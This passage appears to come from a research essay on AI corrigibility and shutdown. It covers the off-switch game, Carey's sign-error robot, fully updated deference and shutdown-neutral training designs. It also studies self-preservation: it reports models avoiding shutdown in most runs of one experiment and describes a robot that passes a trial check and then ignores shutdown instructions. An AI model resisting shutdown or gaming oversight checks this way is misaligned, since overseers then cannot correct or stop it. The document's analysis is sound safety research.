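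A robot is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and their co-authors give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the choice of whether to defer as depending on how confident the agent is in its own decision and in the human's. But a robot whose hypotheses leave out the true objective can be confident for a bad reason. If all its hypotheses imply that an action is good, it will treat even a well-informed adult's objection as a mistake.

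### Carey's faulty reward models

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a programming error has this effect. In one, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ, while the robot initially considers the two values equally likely, so the robot should follow the human's advice.

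The robot's formula has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it read 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. Learning θ doesn't help, because the mistake is in the formula. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases, and even with the best possible results in all the others, the game's expected value is about −1.05.

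Adding a shutdown instruction after the risky action makes no difference, because the faulty robot still expects to gain 2 or 54 by continuing and nothing by shutting down. Hard-coding the robot to obey the instruction raises the expected value to 0.9, because the human recommends the safe action and shuts the robot down if it takes the risky one.

If the robot can find a route that avoids the shutdown instruction, the problem returns. Carey considers giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then even a correctly programmed robot would shut down and accomplish nothing. Another option is to give it exactly the reward it expects from continuing. This works if avoiding the instruction slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, in a system with no incentive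 to remove or evade it. These conditions are much weaker than requiring a correct prior and a correct reward model.

### What happens when the system has finished learning

A related objection, the problem of fully updated deference, concerns a robot that can learn a great deal. Suppose the robot has three candidate objectives. Acting now on a compromise between them is worth 4, and accepting shutdown and leaving matters to humans is worth 6. If these are its only options, it accepts shutdown. But if it can also observe humans until it knows which objective is right, and then pursue that objective for a value of 10, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

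Defenders of objective uncertainty reply that if the right objective is on the list and the robot's other beliefs are accurate, the robot is right to expect a value of 10 and shutting it down would be a mistake. This is a fair reply, but if the right objective is missing, the robot will come to favour whichever listed objective best predicts human behaviour, and can become very confident in it. It will still expect a value of 10, although the true value could be far below zero. Uncertainty about the objective can delay such a mistake while the robot is still learning, but it can't correct an error caused by leaving the right objective off the list.

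Neth has recently argued that the off-switch result also requires a robot that maximises expected utility, is certain to update by Bayes' rule and has accurate access to the human's preferences. Neth gives a second hotel example, with values from −10 to 90, where booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. If the robot mishears yes as no and no as yes more than about 1.2% of the time, asking becomes worse than booking at once.

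Neth also warns that agents with sets of priors may reject free information. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −100, but knows nothing about how the human's approval relates to the action's value. In the worst case, the human approves only when the action is bad, so waiting for approval has an expected value of −5. Acting at once has an expected value of 4.5 under every prior in the set, so a maximin robot, which guards against the worst case, acts without waiting for the human.

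*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI with private information can have an incentive to avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Giving the human more information can strengthen this incentive. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, with an imperfectly rational human, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to keep its off switch, and asks whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring. Such a prior would still need to cover the cases in which the human is right to object.

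### Designs that don't rely on objective uncertainty

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximise a human's utility. The paper's method is meant to make a system accept updates to its goal, whatever that goal is.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent doesn't prefer longer runs to shorter ones, which should remove a common reason to resist shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train for this property with a reward that penalises repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. In small grid worlds, the resulting agents chose almost evenly between lengths and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

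Thorstad objects that this design sacrifices performance. In one grid world, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. An agent trained under the design is supposed to press it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead gives an agent five utilities in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure in a single step is at most a constant times the sum of two errors, one in planning and one in the learned utilities. The second error is the largest difference between the learned and intended utilities over all possible histories. Nobody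 can measure it by sampling, because the difference could be greatest in a situation that no one thought to include. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever violate the safety conditions, although such checks are feasible over a limited number of steps.

These designs give a developer fewer things to get right, but they don't remove the problem of omission, because whether training has produced the desired preferences is itself a question about the system's objective. The system might, for example, have those preferences in training and lose them elsewhere. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining objective uncertainty with incomplete preferences, but acknowledges that an AI might not update as Bayes' rule requires, or at all.

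Experiments so far provide little evidence about omitted objectives. Thorstad reviews a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models, now superseded, solved a series of maths problems after learning that requesting the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so unclear instructions seem to account for much of the behaviour. Thorstad notes that the task involved no significant harm, so it provides little evidence that models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The lack of significant harm also makes the test weak evidence that they would accept shutdown in one.

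### Adding "something else" to the list

The simplest fix is to add a catch-all hypothesis that the system has some objective not otherwise listed. Using it requires a prior, a probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and a loss.

Since nobody knows what such systems would say, the overseer should assume that they always produce the reassuring statement. If the catch-all has prior q and a loss of L, acting remains at least as good as withholding as long as

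q × L ≤ 8 × (1 − q)

for the base prior. Under the worst prior in the contamination class, 6.2 replaces 8.

| Loss under the catch-all | Highest q, base prior | Highest q, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| 10,000 | 0.080% | 0.062% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 |

Using an average loss would require a probability distribution over objectives that nobody has described, though the overseer might prefer an average because many unlisted objectives would presumably be harmless. If the loss has no limit, any positive q rules out acting. The catch-all therefore either prevents every risky decision or depends on a number someone made up.

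A better way to set L is to work out the most damage the system could do with the access it has, which might be limited to a fixed budget and copies of files. Access controls are easier to inspect than motives, although they have to hold even if the system tries to get around them, and people can overlook a way around them as easily as they can overlook an objective.

Human review could also reduce the loss. Suppose H3 has a prior of 1% and the reviewer wrongly approves its plans one time in fifty. Asking a human is then better than withholding as long as M is below about 40,000. If the reviewer always approves H3's plans, the limit drops to about 800, almost the same as for acting without review.

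### Checking the set against the data

Statisticians can check whether a prior conflicts with the data by calculating the probability that the model would produce data at least as surprising as those observed. A very low probability indicates a conflict. Wang and colleagues extend these checks to density ratio classes. They measure surprise by comparing the size of the class after updating with its expected size.

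Checks on a whole class of priors are often weak when the class is wide. In one example, the data are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, and the model is a Poisson distribution, which has equal mean and variance. The sample mean is 1 and the sample variance is 5, so the model looks wrong. Wang and colleagues tested the priors given by the class's lower and upper limits and got probabilities of 0.003 and 0.039, both signs of conflict. The check on the whole class gave 0.79, which showed no conflict. An analyst who widens the class to be safe can therefore make a bad model harder to detect.

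A conflict check can detect an omitted objective when that objective leads to different data. Under the contamination class with ε = 0.1, the probability that a system gives an alarming answer is at most 17%. If five of ten separately trained systems gave alarming answers, the overseer should suspect the set, because the chance of at least five would be below 2% under every prior in it.

H3 would pass any such check on the statements, however refined, because it produces the reassuring statement every time, exactly as H1 predicts.

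Carey describes a subtler failure. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed that a robot follow human instructions for a trial period, check how well its model predicted them, and defer to the human from then on if the predictions were poor. Carey imagines a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always chooses the good one. Because the software doesn't distinguish between them, the robot's predictions appear perfectly accurate during the trial, and the robot always performs the bad action afterward. If the good action is shutting down, the robot passes the check and then ignores shutdown instructions permanently.

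### A prior over sets

An overseer who doubts the declared set could assign probabilities to several sets. Suppose the overseer is 90% confident in an analysis with only H1 and H2, and assigns 10% probability to one in which H3 has a prior of up to 10%. In the worst case, H3 has an overall prior of 10% × 10%, or 1%, and acting is ruled out once M exceeds 792, as before. The two-level description may help the overseer explain the 1%, but it is equivalent to an ordinary prior over the three hypotheses.

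The overseer may also doubt the 90% and replace it with a range. That produces a set of priors over sets, which again reduces to a set of priors over the same hypotheses. Adding another level changes the weights but never adds an objective that was missing from all the sets, so someone eventually has to stop adding levels and defend the list of possible objectives.

### Reporting a radius

The overseer could instead report a robustness radius and leave others to judge whether a larger error is plausible. The density ratio radius of 9 is not enough, because it never gives weight to an omitted objective. The report also needs the limit on omissions from the catch-all formula, which people can use even if they disagree about the probability and severity of an omitted objective. Someone who thinks q is 0.1% can tolerate a loss of 7,992, while someone who thinks it is 5% can tolerate only 152.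 The formula assumes that the base prior on H1 and H2 is right, so it doesn't give a joint limit on both kinds of error. If the prior odds on H1 are also too high by a factor of 3, and should be 3 to 1, the 8 in the formula falls to 5.

A radius is more informative than a verdict, but it isn't enough to decide whether to act. People who want to act can always call the dangerous region implausible, so it matters who makes that judgement.

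### Who chooses the set

An action that has a certificate always keeps it when a prior is removed from the set, because the certificate then has fewer cases to cover. A developer who profits from a certificate therefore has an incentive to declare a narrow set. Suppose the developer privately thinks that H3 has a probability of 1% and that acting would cause a loss of 10,000 if H3 were true. With H3 included, acting has a value of about −92, but with H3 left out, acting can be certified. The people who know most about how training could have gone wrong may have the strongest reason to leave those possibilities out.

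In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a similar conflict between AI providers and regulators. The provider knows more about its model than the regulator, who sees only test results. The burden of proof is on the provider, who must pay a fee to enter the market and choose a licence whose payoff depends on those results. The aim is to design the licences so that providers of non-compliant models can't expect to recover the fee, while every compliant provider can expect a profit from at least one licence.

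Singh and colleagues prove that such licences exist if and only if the distributions of test results that count as non-compliant form a credal set, meaning that the set is closed and contains every mixture of its members. Otherwise, a provider may be able to combine prohibited models into a service that passes. In their example, three prohibited models each produce three outcomes with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, in different orders. A provider that picks one of the models at random for each query produces each outcome one third of the time, which matches none of the models. To refuse this provider a licence, the regulator has to test against every mixture of the three models, not only the models themselves.

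Ordinary checklists can create this loophole. If a model is non-compliant whenever it fails any one of several requirements, some mixtures of non-compliant results usually count as compliant. The regulator can prohibit those mixtures too, but this may exclude providers that meet every requirement. A certificate over a set of priors doesn't have this loophole, because adding mixtures of those priors never changes its bounds.

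However, the licences can't solve the problem of H3. Their payoff depends only on the evidence, so if H1 and H3 produce the same distribution of evidence, every licence has the same expected payoff under both and can't attract one while deterring the other. The regulator would need different evidence, such as the model's internal activity or records of harm after deployment, though the loss may already have occurred by the time those records exist.

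Letting the regulator choose the set is safer but not neutral. Officials who would be blamed for an accident but get no credit for a useful system's benefits have an incentive to declare a set so wide that no risky action could qualify. An independent body could provide more balance by publishing the list of hypotheses before testing begins and letting outsiders propose additions. The developer would then have to answer each addition, either with evidence that distinguishes it from H1 or with a limit on the damage. If the body accepted H3 with a prior of 1%, the developer could still obtain a certificate over the contamination class by showing that the system's access keeps the loss below 614.
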